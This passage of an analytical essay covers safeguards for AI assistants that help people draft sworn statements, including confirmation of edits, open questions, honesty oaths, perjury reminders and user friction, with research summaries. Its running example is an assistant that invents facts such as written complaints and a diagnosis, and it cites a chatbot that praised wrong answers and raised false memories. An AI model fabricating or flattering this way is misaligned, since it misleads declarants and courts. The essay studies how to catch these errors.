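4. After a "yes", it asks "How do you know?" The declarant types whether they saw, heard or did it themselves, or names the person or document that told them.
5. After any other answer, the original wording comes back. If there was no original, the claim disappears.

Here is the procedure applied to three claims from the tenant's rewritten statement.

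| | Complaints | Length of the outage | Son's illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | "What did you do about the heat?" | "How was the heating that winter?" | "How was your son that winter?" |
| Tenant's answer | "I caught the manager in the hallway two or three times." | "Terrible in December. I don't remember January so well." | "He coughed for weeks. I took him to the clinic." |
| Draft | "I told the manager a few times." | "the heat was out a lot" | "My son got sick." |
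| Edit | "my repeated written complaints" | "Throughout December and January" | "my son's pneumonia" |
| Claim to confirm | You complained in writing. | The heat was out for all of December and January. | Your son had pneumonia. |
| Is this true? | No | Unsure | Yes |
| How do you know? | Not asked | Not asked | "The doctor at the clinic told me." |
| Result | Draft wording restored | Draft wording restored | Claim kept, with its source |

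The assistant had put everything into one sentence, so software can't delete "written" and leave readable text. The software should restore the draft's sentences, which don't mention the invented letters, and add the confirmed diagnosis separately: "In the winter the heat was out a lot. I told the manager a few times. My son got sick. The doctor at the clinic told me that he had pneumonia."

"Not what I said" is for claims that the declarant might believe but never made. The tenant may suspect that the landlord left the heat off on purpose, and if "yes" and "no" were the only choices, he might well say "yes" to "wilfully refused". The extra answer lets him reject the phrase without calling it false.

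When an edit drops a claim, the assistant needs to ask a different question. It shows the tenant his own words about the manager, asks "Do you want to leave this out?", and restores them unless he answers "yes". A "no" can also mean the draft was wrong. If an edit changes "around nine" to "9 p.m.", the declarant may realise it was really ten. The assistant should therefore show the restored sentence once more and let the declarant correct it.

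### Why the open question comes first

A declarant can say "yes" to "Is this right?" just because the sentence feels familiar. If he is asked "What happened next?", he has no sentence to recognise and must recall the hallway himself. When "written complaints" then appears beside his own answer, the conflict is easy to see.

Asking the tenant what happened works only if he hasn't read the rewrite yet and the question, like a good placeholder, doesn't suggest an answer. A claim missing from his answer may still be true. He may have sent a letter and not thought to mention it, so he still needs to see the claim.

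A suggested answer can strongly influence people even when they have the evidence in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. Each came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

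The experiment measured how much a wrong suggestion sways people, not whether answering first helps, so the case for the open question still rests partly on reasoning. But a tenant trying to remember last winter has less to go on than a radiologist looking at an image, and so may be easier to sway.

### Giving reasons helps more than separate clicks

People seem likely to choose more carefully if they have to decide on each edit separately. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested this in *Think Before You Accept*, using a data science course at an American university. Students had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for analysing educational data. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then gave each student eight suggestions for improving the proposal, all on one screen with a note that AI can make mistakes.

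The researchers designed four of the suggestions to be sound and four to be flawed. The flawed ones were a fabricated or misapplied theory with fictitious references, a recommendation to use irrelevant data, a misinterpretation of possible results, and a structure that didn't suit a proposal.

Students were randomly assigned to three groups. The batch group could accept all the suggestions, reject them all or accept some. The second group had to accept or reject each suggestion, and the third also had to type a brief reason for each decision. The main comparison is between the second and third groups, which had 129 students in total.

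| Group | Students | Flawed suggestions accepted | Sound suggestions accepted | Students who accepted all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 62 | No usable data | No usable data | 32.3% |
| Separate decisions | 65 | 65% | 81% | 30.8% |
| Separate decisions with reasons | 64 | 41% | 86% | 15.6% |

A technical error stopped batch students who chose "some" from selecting more than one suggestion, so only their initial choice is usable. Even so, the share who accepted everything was almost the same in the batch group, which decided with one click, as in the group that made eight separate decisions, so deciding separately gave students little extra protection.

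Asking students for reasons cut their acceptance of flawed suggestions by 24 percentage points. Their acceptance of sound suggestions rose slightly, but the rise wasn't statistically significant. So students who had to give reasons became better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, and didn't just reject more of everything. The drop in the share who accepted all eight suggestions is less certain (p = 0.068 for the comparison with separate decisions).

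Many of the reasons were shallow. Students accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "worth adding" and "it's reasonable", or repeated the AI's claims about their benefits. Some rejected every flawed suggestion as "Not really necessary". Students often made good decisions for poor reasons too. Of those who rejected the fabricated theory, 24 said it contradicted their hypothesis or was irrelevant to it, while only 14 mentioned that it might be untrue.

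A declarant could easily make the same mistake. A tenant may want "written complaints" in the statement because it makes the case stronger, but that isn't evidence that he wrote any. The procedure therefore has declarants answer "How do you know?" instead of "Why do you accept this?" A tenant who has to type "I emailed him on 12 January" is more likely to notice that he didn't. Tao and colleagues did not test that question, though, and a declarant in a hurry could type "I was there" after every claim.

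The percentages also don't predict how often people accept bad edits in ordinary use, because half the suggestions were flawed on purpose and the exercise was ungraded. The experiment can't separate the effect of giving a reason from the effect of spending longer on the decision.

Tao and colleagues suspect that giving reasons mostly helps people who already know enough to spot the flaw. A declarant usually knows whether he wrote a letter, so confirmation should work fairly well for claims about what he did. It will probably work less well for "causing my son's pneumonia", which the tenant may believe without any way to know it.

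### Confirming without reading

Showing people the original beside the edit makes checking easier, but they may still not check. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *TreeWriter*, had 12 university students revise a 4,000-word article and write an 800-word essay with each of two tools. These were Google Docs with the Gemini assistant and TreeWriter, the researchers' own editor, which arranges a document as a tree of sections. Before TreeWriter applied an AI edit, it opened a confirmation dialogue that showed the original text beside the highlighted changes. Writers could alter the edit before accepting it.

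Some participants made good use of the highlighting. One said it saved time and effort, and another noticed that the AI had turned a point about plagiarism into one about cheating. When revising the article, participants rated their control over edits at 5.0 out of 7 with TreeWriter and 3.75 with Google Docs. But many said they often accepted suggestions without looking closely.

Zhang and colleagues don't report how often this happened, and the participants had little reason to care about an article the researchers had supplied. Still, it is a concern for sworn statements, because a declarant who feels in control of the edits may believe he has checked a page when he has only clicked through it.

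### Doctors signing off AI drafts

Doctors who send AI-drafted replies to patients are closer to declarants, because they are responsible for what the message says. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a physician reviewed 100 drafts from Stanford's health system and found at least one error in 57. That overstates the usual rate, because the researchers deliberately included many drafts that an automated checker had already flagged. The errors included problems of tone and workflow as well as false statements.

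Doctors often leave most of a draft as it is. In *The effect of using a large language model* (2024), replies that doctors wrote without AI averaged 34 words, while the AI drafts averaged 169 and the doctors' edited versions averaged 160. In 7.1% of survey responses, doctors judged that the unedited draft posed a risk of severe harm. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* found that doctors who used more than a tenth of a draft kept about 86% of it. Neither study proves that doctors let errors through, since a good draft needs little editing.

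In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye surgeons in India answered patients' questions about cataract surgery. When they could edit an AI draft directly, they changed only 34 of 144 drafts. The drafts were mostly accurate, and other doctors rated the resulting answers as more accurate than those written from scratch. But one surgeon, who would have told the patient to wait two weeks before washing the hair, left in advice to wait one week because it was "not completely wrong".

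"Not completely wrong" may be a good enough standard for general advice, but it is too low for a sworn statement. By that standard, a tenant who complained repeatedly in a hallway, but only aloud, could confirm the phrase "repeated written complaints". The assistant should therefore explain that "yes" means the claim is true exactly as written.

The surgeons could also tell the AI what to change instead of editing the text themselves. Five times, it didn't do what they asked. In one case, it deleted the second sentence of an answer when told to remove the third. Highlighted changes and an undo option helped the surgeons catch such errors quickly. Because the language model can make the wrong edit, ordinary software, not the model, should restore a declarant's original wording when they say "no" to a change.

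Training in how to use AI doesn't seem to be enough to prevent misplaced trust. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had received such training. Diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% among those who got error-free AI advice and 73.3% among those who got flawed advice.

Human review can still remove many errors. According to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But omissions may be particularly hard for reviewers to find, which is a good reason to ask about dropped claims separately.

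### Approval fatigue

People can become less careful with each answer when they are asked more questions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts.

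Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the 97% could partly reflect good judgement. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives clearer evidence. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A declarant confirming a 60-claim statement line by line would pass 50 prompts before the end.

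Anthropic published these figures to support replacing the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a declarant. Software can often detect a dangerous command without the programmer's help, but it can't determine whether the tenant wrote a letter. The declarant still has to confirm such facts, so the main way to reduce fatigue is to ask fewer questions.

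Another of Anthropic's figures gives some support to asking fewer, larger questions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They may just disagree with plans more often, but they don't approve everything by reflex.

### Every claim or only the changes?

Confirming a statement with 60 claims would take 15 minutes if the declarant spent 15 seconds on each. Fifteen seconds is a reasonable guess when the declarant doesn't have to write a reason. In the classroom experiment, students who made separate decisions and didn't accept everything took a median of 120.5 seconds for eight suggestions, or about 15 seconds each. Among students who also had to give reasons, those who didn't accept everything took 296.6 seconds, or about 37 seconds each.

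The time needed to confirm only the substantive changes depends on how many claims the edit changes. The table's figure for a light edit is based on an assumed 12 changes among the 60 claims. The figure for a full rewrite is based on the proportion in the tenant's example, where eight of the nine rows in the comparison had changed.

| What the declarant confirms | Number of claims | At 15 seconds each | At 37 seconds each |
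|---|---|---|---|
| Every claim | 60 | 15 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Substantive changes in a light edit | 12 | 3 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Substantive changes in a full rewrite | 53 | 13 minutes | 33 minutes |

Even without the open questions, which would add some time, 37 minutes is long enough that many declarants would give up or start clicking through without reading. Three to seven minutes is far more realistic, but only if the edit is light.

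Full rewrites also often change meaning. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) reports that none of 28 AI rewrites of whole research papers passed checks on their meaning. For example, the rewrites changed expressions of doubt or confused planned work with completed work. The researchers switched to editing paragraph by paragraph, which would be sensible for a declarant too.

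Confirming only the changes misses errors that were already in the draft. If the tenant wrote that the boiler failed on 3 March but it failed on 5 March, the assistant won't ask about the date if the edit keeps it. It also won't ask about an unchanged sentence that says "the landlord knew about the boiler" without explaining how the tenant knows this.

It also misses any change that the software wrongly treats as harmless. *Ranking Agreement* found real misses by its own checkers. *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) tested a fact-by-fact comparison on AI edits meant to make medical answers more empathetic. Two urologists found that the edits had added unrequested follow-up recommendations and speculative clinical statements. The comparison caught most of the medically important errors, but if it were used on a sworn statement, the declarant would never be asked about the errors it missed.

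Confirming every claim would give the declarant a chance to catch both kinds of error, but it wouldn't prevent several true sentences from creating a false impression. For example, "I complained on Monday. On Tuesday the heat went off" suggests retaliation, even if the tenant can honestly confirm both claims and knows that the boiler broke down by itself.

A mixed procedure would cover more of these risks in a reasonable time. For a light edit, the declarant could type his grounds for each of the 12 changed claims, which takes about seven minutes, and give quick answers on the other 48, which would take another 12 minutes. The changed claims should come first, while he is still paying attention. He should then read the whole statement aloud, which helped witnesses catch most of the alterations in Christianson's experiment and might also expose a misleading sequence.

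Nobody has shown that this mixture works better than either method alone. If 20 minutes is still too long, the assistant could skip unchanged claims that nobody is likely to dispute, such as the tenant's address, and keep the questions about dates, names and who said what.

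## Does a reminder about perjury make people more truthful?

After the tenant confirms his claims and before he signs, the assistant can remind him that the law punishes false statements. The reminder might deter him from lying, make him read the page more carefully, or leave proof that he was warned. Experiments provide fairly good evidence that honesty oaths, in which people promise to tell the truth, make people more truthful, but much less evidence about threats of punishment. There is almost no evidence that either makes people check a text more carefully.

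### Signing at the top of the form

For several years, the best-known advice for getting honest answers on forms was to move the signature to the top. In 2012, Shu, Mazar and colleagues reported that people cheated less if they signed a declaration of honesty before filling in a form than if they signed at the end. Signing first was supposed to make people think about ethics before they could cheat.

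In one experiment, 101 people solved maths puzzles for a dollar per puzzle and reported their own scores. Of those who signed at the bottom of a mock tax form, 79% overstated their scores, compared with 37% of those who signed at the top. In another, customers of an insurance company reported their cars' mileage, and those who signed at the top reported about 2,400 more miles than those who signed at the bottom. Governments around the world tried to apply the finding.

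*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) then reported six experiments with 5,794 people. Its co-authors included all five people who wrote the original paper. Participants rolled dice, unscrambled words or solved puzzles, and could earn more by exaggerating their results. Signing first made no detectable difference in any of the experiments. The last one repeated the original puzzle study with 1,235 people, enough for a good chance of detecting an effect one-seventh the size of the original.

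Kristal and colleagues also noticed a problem in the insurance data. Before the experiment began, the cars of customers in the sign-at-the-bottom group had about 15,000 more miles than those in the sign-at-the-top group, a difference that random assignment should not produce. The journal withdrew the 2012 paper in September 2021. Its notice, *Retraction for Shu et al., Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient* (2021), cites evidence from three researchers who write the blog Data Colada.

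Two years later, in *Data Falsificada (Part 1)*, the same bloggers, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2023), reported that someone had fabricated the insurance data and that a different person had tampered with the puzzle data. A hidden file inside the puzzle spreadsheet preserved the order in which Excel had first calculated the rows. That order indicated that somebody had moved several participants from one group to another by hand.

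So an assistant has no reason to move the signature to the top of a declaration. But Kristal and colleagues compared two signature positions, and they said they were making no claim about whether oaths or honesty statements work in general.

### Which honesty oaths reduce cheating

*I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test of that question. Nature Human Behaviour published it in January 2025 as *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty*. In the experiment, 21,506 people in Britain and the United States earned small sums by sorting numbers into odd and even. They then reported their income and paid 35% of the reported amount in tax, which went to the Red Cross, so anyone who reported less kept more. The researchers randomly gave each participant one of 21 oaths or no oath.

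On average, people who took no oath declared 82.3% of their income, and people who took one declared 86.2%. Ten of the 21 oaths did reliably better than no oath, by an estimated 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The table shows some of the wordings. Except where noted, each one added a sentence or phrase to the plain oath.

| Oath | Income declared | Tax lost | Reliably better than no oath? |
|---|---|---|---|
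| None | 82.3% | 21.9% | |
| Plain: "I hereby declare that I will provide honest information in this study" | 85.0% | 18.1% | No |
| Plain oath, but about "reporting my final income from the sorting task" | 89.7% | 11.6% | Yes |
| "I understand that misreporting is forbidden in this study" | 89.4% | 12.0% | Yes |
| Dishonest reporting is "a fraudulent way of getting money I do not deserve" | 88.2% | 13.7% | Yes |
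| Plain oath, but with "swear upon my honor" | 84.5% | 18.5% | No |
| "I am an honest person" | 84.7% | 17.9% | No |
| "To earn the trust of my fellow citizens" | 82.7% | 21.2% | No |

The most effective oath named the exact act in which people might cheat, and it nearly halved the lost tax. Appeals to honour and good character did little. These results cast doubt on how well the American formula, "the foregoing is true and correct", works, because it covers a whole document in general terms, much as the plain oath did.

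The ranking of the oaths is less certain than their overall benefit. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Zickfeld and colleagues found that none of the other 20 oaths was significantly better than the plain one. Behavioural scientists, finance workers and members of the public tried to predict the results, but their rankings had almost no relation to the actual ranking.

Timing mattered only slightly. People declared 87.4% of their income if they took the oath just before reporting it and 85.0% if they took it before the sorting task. Overall, retyping the oath was not significantly better than ticking a box, but for the most specific oath, the gain was 12.6 points with retyping and 5.0 with a tick. With 21 oaths to compare, this difference could be partly luck.

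Two of the dozens of collaborators on this study also co-wrote the retracted 2012 paper, but Zickfeld handled and analysed the data, which are public. A bigger concern is that participants had little to gain by cheating. The average participant earned 49 pence and could save about 17 pence, whereas the tenant may have months of rent at stake.

### When people admit to themselves that they are lying

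An oath to tell the truth may not restrain people who don't see what they are doing as lying. Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2019), in *Truth Telling Under Oath*, tested this with 240 players who each saw a die roll and sent another player a message about it. A false message could bring one or both of them more money. Half the senders were invited to sign an oath beforehand, and nearly all did. Separately, half the senders read neutral instructions and half read instructions that called a false message a lie.

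| Instructions | False messages without oath | False messages with oath |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 34.2% | 30.4% |
| Called a false message a lie | 25.4% | 17.1% |

The oath had a statistically significant effect only with the blunter instructions. There, the number of players who told the truth in all four rounds rose from 14 of 60 to 32 of 60. (In a follow-up in which each player made a single decision, the oath reduced lying with neutral instructions too.)

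The tenant could easily take "my repeated written complaints" for legal phrasing, so a reminder would need to state plainly that the phrase is false if he never wrote to the landlord.

The experiment closest to sworn evidence is Jacquemet, Launay and colleagues' *Does the oath enhance truth-telling in eyewitness testimony?* (2026). People watched a video and answered questions about it, with payments that could reward lying. An oath reduced deception by 39.2%, with a plausible range of about 20% to 60%. It did not make truthful witnesses perform any worse.

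Oaths don't affect everyone equally. *Who'll stop lying under oath?* (Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues, 2019) reports two tax experiments in which an oath made some partial liars fully honest but left the number of chronic liars unchanged. The larger tax study doesn't quite fit this pattern, because its most effective oath cut the share of people who declared no income at all from 9.4% to 4.8%. Cagala, Glogowsky and colleagues (2024) reported a null result in *Commitment requests do not affect truth-telling in laboratory and online experiments*.

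People who break an oath may also lie differently. *Promise-Keeping and the Internal Judge* (Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval, 2026) found that oaths greatly increased truth-telling, but that people who broke their promise avoided lies that others could detect and became ambiguous instead. A tenant doing the same might replace "I wrote to him three times" with "I made my complaints known", which the landlord's lawyer would find much harder to disprove.

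### Warnings that name a penalty

None of these experiments tested a threat of prosecution. Some contributors to the large tax study suggested adding a punishment, but most of the team voted against such changes because testing them properly would have required extra comparison groups. The closest wording was "misreporting is forbidden", which states a rule but no penalty.

A warning that perjury can bring five years in prison might therefore work better or worse than an oath. It gives a dishonest declarant another reason to stop, but it may also lead him to consider his chances of getting caught. A tenant who thinks nobody is prosecuted for lying about a boiler may find the threat easier to dismiss than a promise he has just made. Both possibilities are guesses until someone compares warnings and oaths in a test with real stakes.

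### Why a threat does not reveal a changed sentence

Deterrence works on someone who is deciding whether to assert something he knows is false. A tenant who has overlooked the word "written" would sign whatever the penalty, because he thinks he is telling the truth.

The reminder could still help him indirectly if it made him check the page. A simple model shows when that is likely. Let q be the chance, in his own estimation, that the page contains a false sentence he would find by checking. Let L be the harm that such a sentence would do him, measured in hours he would give up to avoid it, and let t be the time that checking takes. Checking seems worthwhile if

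q × L > t

Suppose L is 50 hours, and the tenant trusts the assistant enough to put q at one in a thousand. Checking is then worth three minutes to him, so he won't spend 20 minutes on it. A frightening warning that doubles L raises the value to six minutes, which is still too little. If the assistant instead tells him that it has added three facts he never mentioned, he may raise q to one half, and checking becomes worth 25 hours. The numbers are invented and nobody reasons this precisely, but a warning about the penalty mainly changes L, while the tenant's mistake is in his estimate of q.

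He might take the warning itself as a hint that something is wrong, which would raise q a little the first time. But if the same warning appears under every document, including the accurate ones, he will soon learn that it isn't evidence of an error in the one he is signing.

None of the oath experiments asked people to check a text for errors. The nearest evidence on effort comes from *Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?* (Jacquemet, James and colleagues, 2021), in which online workers had to flip a coin and report the number of heads. Some lied about the result, and some shirked the task. An oath reduced big lies by roughly 27% but had no effect on shirking.

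Decision times support the same conclusion. Tobias Beck found in *How the honesty oath works* (2021) that people who told the truth decided faster under oath, while liars took longer. In the die game with neutral instructions, the oath raised liars' median decision time from 31 to 37 seconds but didn't change honest players' times. A declarant who hasn't noticed an invented sentence believes he is being honest, so an oath may not slow him down. These results are only suggestive, because the players were choosing what to report rather than proofreading.

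Hancock signed his declaration in *Kohls v. Ellison* under penalty of perjury and still missed the invented citations. The judge was less forgiving of the error because Hancock had signed under that penalty. One case can't show that such wording never prompts people to check their statements.

### What an accurate reminder says

A reminder should describe the law correctly. Perjury and contempt both depend on the signer's belief, so a suitable text might read:

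> You can be punished for signing something that you know is false or do not believe. An honest mistake is not perjury. If you are unsure, say so. "I do not remember" is an acceptable answer.

For an English witness statement, the reminder should refer to contempt of court instead of perjury. Any maximum sentence it mentions should be the one that applies to that document and court.

By contrast, the warning "Any false statement may result in prosecution" is wrong about honest mistakes and could frighten the tenant into removing true facts. He may delete "I told the manager a few times" because he can't say whether it was two or three, and "My son got sick" because he isn't a doctor. The declaration would then contain nothing false but omit most of his case.

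The eyewitness experiment is somewhat reassuring because truthful witnesses did no worse under oath. But they had sworn to be honest and had not read a warning about prison. A proper test of perjury warnings would have to count the true facts people leave out as well as the false claims they remove. Otherwise, a warning that halved the number of both true and false statements might look like a success.

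### One reminder at the end or one beside the added claim

Suppose the tenant has the full rewrite in front of him, with a reminder above the signature that false statements are punishable. Nothing in the reminder draws his attention to the letters, so he thinks about the cold flat, the manager and his son's cough, all of which were real, and signs.

A reminder attached to the claim could look like this:

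> The assistant added that you complained in writing. Your draft says "I told the manager a few times." Did you send a letter, email or text? If you did not, the added statement is false, and knowingly signing it could be perjury. If you are unsure, you can keep your own words.

This version tells the tenant which fact is new, who added it, and how to remove it. It also names the specific act, as the most successful oath did, and calls a false sentence false, as the blunter instructions did in the die game. No experiment has compared the two kinds of perjury reminder. The nearest result is from InkSync, where warnings about specific new information, together with tools for checking it, helped people reject more of the false edits. Those warnings did not mention any penalty, so most of the benefit could come from pointing out the right words, and the mention of perjury may contribute little.

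Too many reminders would bring back approval fatigue, and some declarants would feel accused. The assistant doesn't need to mention the penalty beside a corrected spelling, or even beside every substantive change. In the tenant's rewrite, it could reserve the reminder for the three claims with no counterpart in his draft: that he complained in writing, that the landlord wilfully refused to provide heat, and that the cold made his son ill. For the word "pneumonia", asking who made the diagnosis would be more useful than warning him about the penalty.

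One short reminder should still appear before the signature, because the tenant may have put false statements in the draft himself. The assistant won't mark those as additions, so only a general reminder covers them.

### Proof of a warning, and whom it protects

A reminder can also serve as evidence that the declarant knew the consequences of a false statement. A general notice adds very little to that evidence, because the signed document already shows that the declarant was warned. The American formula contains the words "under penalty of perjury", and the English statement of truth mentions contempt of court.

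A record of the specific reminder proves more than a record of the general notice. If the tenant answered "yes" when asked about the letters he never sent, he could hardly say later that he had overlooked the word "written". If he answered "unsure" and the assistant restored his own words, the record would show that he had taken care. A record of the general notice leaves him worse off than a record of either answer, because it shows that he saw a warning but not that anyone pointed out the invented sentence.

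This is why critics can fairly object that reminders protect the company behind the assistant more than the person using it. A line of text under every draft takes almost no effort to add, and when the tenant complains that the software invented the letters, the company can reply that it told him to check. The notice makes a risk the assistant created look like the tenant's carelessness. Whether or not such a notice would protect the company in court, it can discourage people from complaining.

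Telling the tenant about the law is worthwhile because he is responsible for the statement whether or not anyone reminds him, and he is better off knowing this while he can still change the text. But that hardly justifies giving him only a reminder when the same software could have shown him the added claim or left it out.

The specific reminder is harder to dismiss as the company protecting itself, because the words "Added by the assistant" record the company's part in the error as well as the tenant's decision. If he closes the reminder without answering, the assistant should restore "I told the manager a few times", so that he doesn't swear by default to letters the assistant made up.

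## How do users experience these safeguards, and why do they resist them?

Each safeguard makes the tenant read, type or decide something when he only wanted a better paragraph. If the questions annoy or upset him, he may click through them, give up on the declaration, or paste his draft into another chatbot.

No published study appears to have measured how people preparing sworn statements react to change logs, placeholders, line-by-line confirmation or perjury reminders. Researchers have built writing tools for self-represented litigants and survivors of abuse, and interviewed asylum applicants, but they were studying other things. Reactions to these safeguards can therefore only be inferred from other settings.

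### Writing tools for people without lawyers

*In With the Old* (Lauritsen and Westermann, 2026) makes the closest proposal, which is to add a chatbot to LawHelp Interactive, a free American service that produces over a million packages of legal documents a year. People in Washington State can use the service to apply for a court order against domestic violence, but halfway through a long questionnaire they reach an empty box where they have to describe what happened. The paper suggests that the chatbot would ask questions, draft the account and then show it to the user with the question "Does this seem accurate and complete?"

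Asking an applicant to confirm a whole page with one question is weak protection, because a frightened applicant could approve an invented sentence along with 20 true ones. The proposed chatbot would also ask leading questions. Lauritsen and Westermann acknowledge the danger of "excessive suggestiveness" and expect some lawyers to call such help "coaching the witness".

The researchers tested part of the idea with GPT-4o on 15 simulated texts, and wrote the users' answers themselves. Five of the texts were letters from tenants about problems in their apartments. The model asked about everything missing from these letters, and sometimes also asked how the tenant had contacted the landlord and whether the landlord had replied. The tenant with the cold flat needs to be asked the same questions. The researchers found no invented facts in the corrected texts, but they didn't count added details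 that seemed to follow from a stated fact, such as financial damage from the loss of a laptop. Adding such a detail to a sworn statement would be a substantive change.

Another pilot tool helps survivors report the sharing of intimate images without consent. *An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation* (2026) says the tool is meant to relieve "blank page anxiety" and that lay users have not yet evaluated it. The idea is encouraging for the safeguards, because a person who can't start a page may find it easier to answer an open question, such as "What happened first?", and could experience the question as help.

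### How people rated friction in an early experiment

Friction is a step added to slow users down so they think before accepting something. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested it on 199 online workers. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions but misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

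Each participant worked with two versions of the system. Some versions showed the suggestion and an explanation at once. Three others added friction by requiring participants to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first and then decide whether to change it. One version had no AI.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Suggestion with friction |
|---|---|---|---|
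| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | | 64% | 48% |
| Would like to use the system often (out of 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Trusted the suggestions (out of 5) | | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Found the system complex (out of 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Friction cut over-reliance on wrong suggestions from 64% to 48%. But when the AI was wrong, people who had never seen its suggestion still did much better than people who had seen it with friction. This is a good reason for an assistant to leave out an invented detail rather than add it with a warning.

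According to the paper's summary, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The average ratings show a weaker pattern. People found the versions with friction more complex, but the differences in trust and in wanting to use the system were not statistically significant. The stronger claim is based on correlations showing that participants who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. That could happen with any design, since people who trust an AI are more likely to accept its mistakes.

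Buçinca and colleagues also used a short questionnaire to compare the benefits for people who enjoy thinking hard and people who enjoy it less. When the AI was wrong, friction raised the success rate at spotting the right ingredient from 8% to 29% in the first group and from 9% to 26% in the second. When participants also had to pick the best replacement, only the first group improved significantly. Most participants had been to college, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who struggle to read.

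Later experiments also found that friction helps, though they don't settle whether people dislike it. In Tao and colleagues' data science class, typing a reason made students better at rejecting flawed suggestions. The researchers suspected that this mainly helps people who know enough to see the flaw. InkSync's users rated its warnings highly, although they checked only about a third of the suggestions. A declarant knows more about the events in his statement than a student knows about theories of education, so he should benefit more if he is willing to give a reason.

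### A deadline

A tenant whose declaration is due in an hour won't want to confirm 60 claims. The assistant can ask when he has to file and, if time is short, correct only the spelling and grammar, which adds no claims and leaves him very little to confirm. If it has already proposed substantive changes, it should ask him to confirm the riskiest first, such as those about the letters, and drop any he doesn't reach. If he runs out of time, the declaration will be less polished but will still be his own account.

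A compulsory wait is the wrong kind of friction for someone in a hurry. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three kinds of friction they tested, so their results give no reason to prefer a 30-second delay to asking for the person's own answer first. The tenant can at least use his own answer in his statement.

The assistant can also tell him that courts sometimes allow more time, without promising that this court will.

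### The belief that courts reward dramatic language

The tenant may think the rewrite sounds like a winning document and his own three sentences sound weak. He has some reason to, since lawyers do write that way.

American federal filings offer some evidence against the belief that a document wins because it sounds like a lawyer wrote it. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) studied about 2.8 million civil filings and used writing style to estimate which complaints (the documents that start lawsuits) people had drafted with AI. The complaints flagged as AI-drafted cited more authorities, but there was no evidence that they won more often, and courts were more likely to dismiss them. This doesn't prove that AI drafting hurts a case, because people with weaker cases may be more likely to use it. The findings also may not apply to declarations, which give evidence rather than make allegations.

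A better response is to show the tenant what the landlord's lawyer could do with each version. A record of one warm day would disprove a sworn statement that the heat was out "throughout December and January", but not one that it was "out a lot". If the tenant swears to "repeated written complaints", the lawyer will ask to see them. If he swears that he caught the manager in the hallway two or three times, the lawyer can ask for the dates, and the tenant can truthfully say that he doesn't remember.

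Specific, modest claims should therefore hold up better under cross-examination, though this is inferred from how questioning works, not measured. But a modest claim like "out a lot" may be too vague to win a rent refund, so the assistant should help the tenant find details he can really remember. For example, he may know that the heat was off on his son's birthday because the family ate the cake in their coats. That detail is more persuasive than "throughout", and he can defend it because he was there.

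### Feeling accused

The question "Are you sure this is true?" can sound like an accusation, especially to someone a landlord, partner or official has already called a liar. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), survivors who judged AI advice about abuse carried out through phones and other technology preferred empathetic and encouraging replies to neutral or detached ones.

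The assistant can avoid much of the offence by admitting that it made the edit. It can say, "I added that you complained in writing, but your draft doesn't say so. Did you?" This accurately describes what happened and treats the software's edit as the problem. The assistant can also explain that it asks everyone about added facts because the other side may ask about them too.

When the assistant expresses sympathy, it must not vouch for the user's story. In Chan and colleagues' robbery experiment, a chatbot that praised people's wrong answers left them with more false memories than a plain survey did. *Resisting Humanization* (Rossi, Huyskes and Jorgensen, 2026) also cites research showing that warm, empathetic replies can make an AI system less trustworthy. The assistant can say that the winter sounds hard, but it shouldn't tell the tenant that his written complaints are powerful evidence.

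### Distress at rereading

Line-by-line confirmation may require a survivor of domestic violence to read about an assault ten times in one evening. The open questions could be worse, because she would have to describe the assault again after already writing it down.

The simplest remedy is to edit those passages as little as possible. If the assistant corrects only the spelling in her account of the assault, it has no new claims to ask about. If it needs a fact, it should ask only for that fact, let her stop and come back later, and let her choose the order of the questions. She should read the finished statement before signing, but she can do this on another day with a friend or an advocate beside her. LawHelp Interactive already lets a legal aid lawyer review and edit a user's answers.

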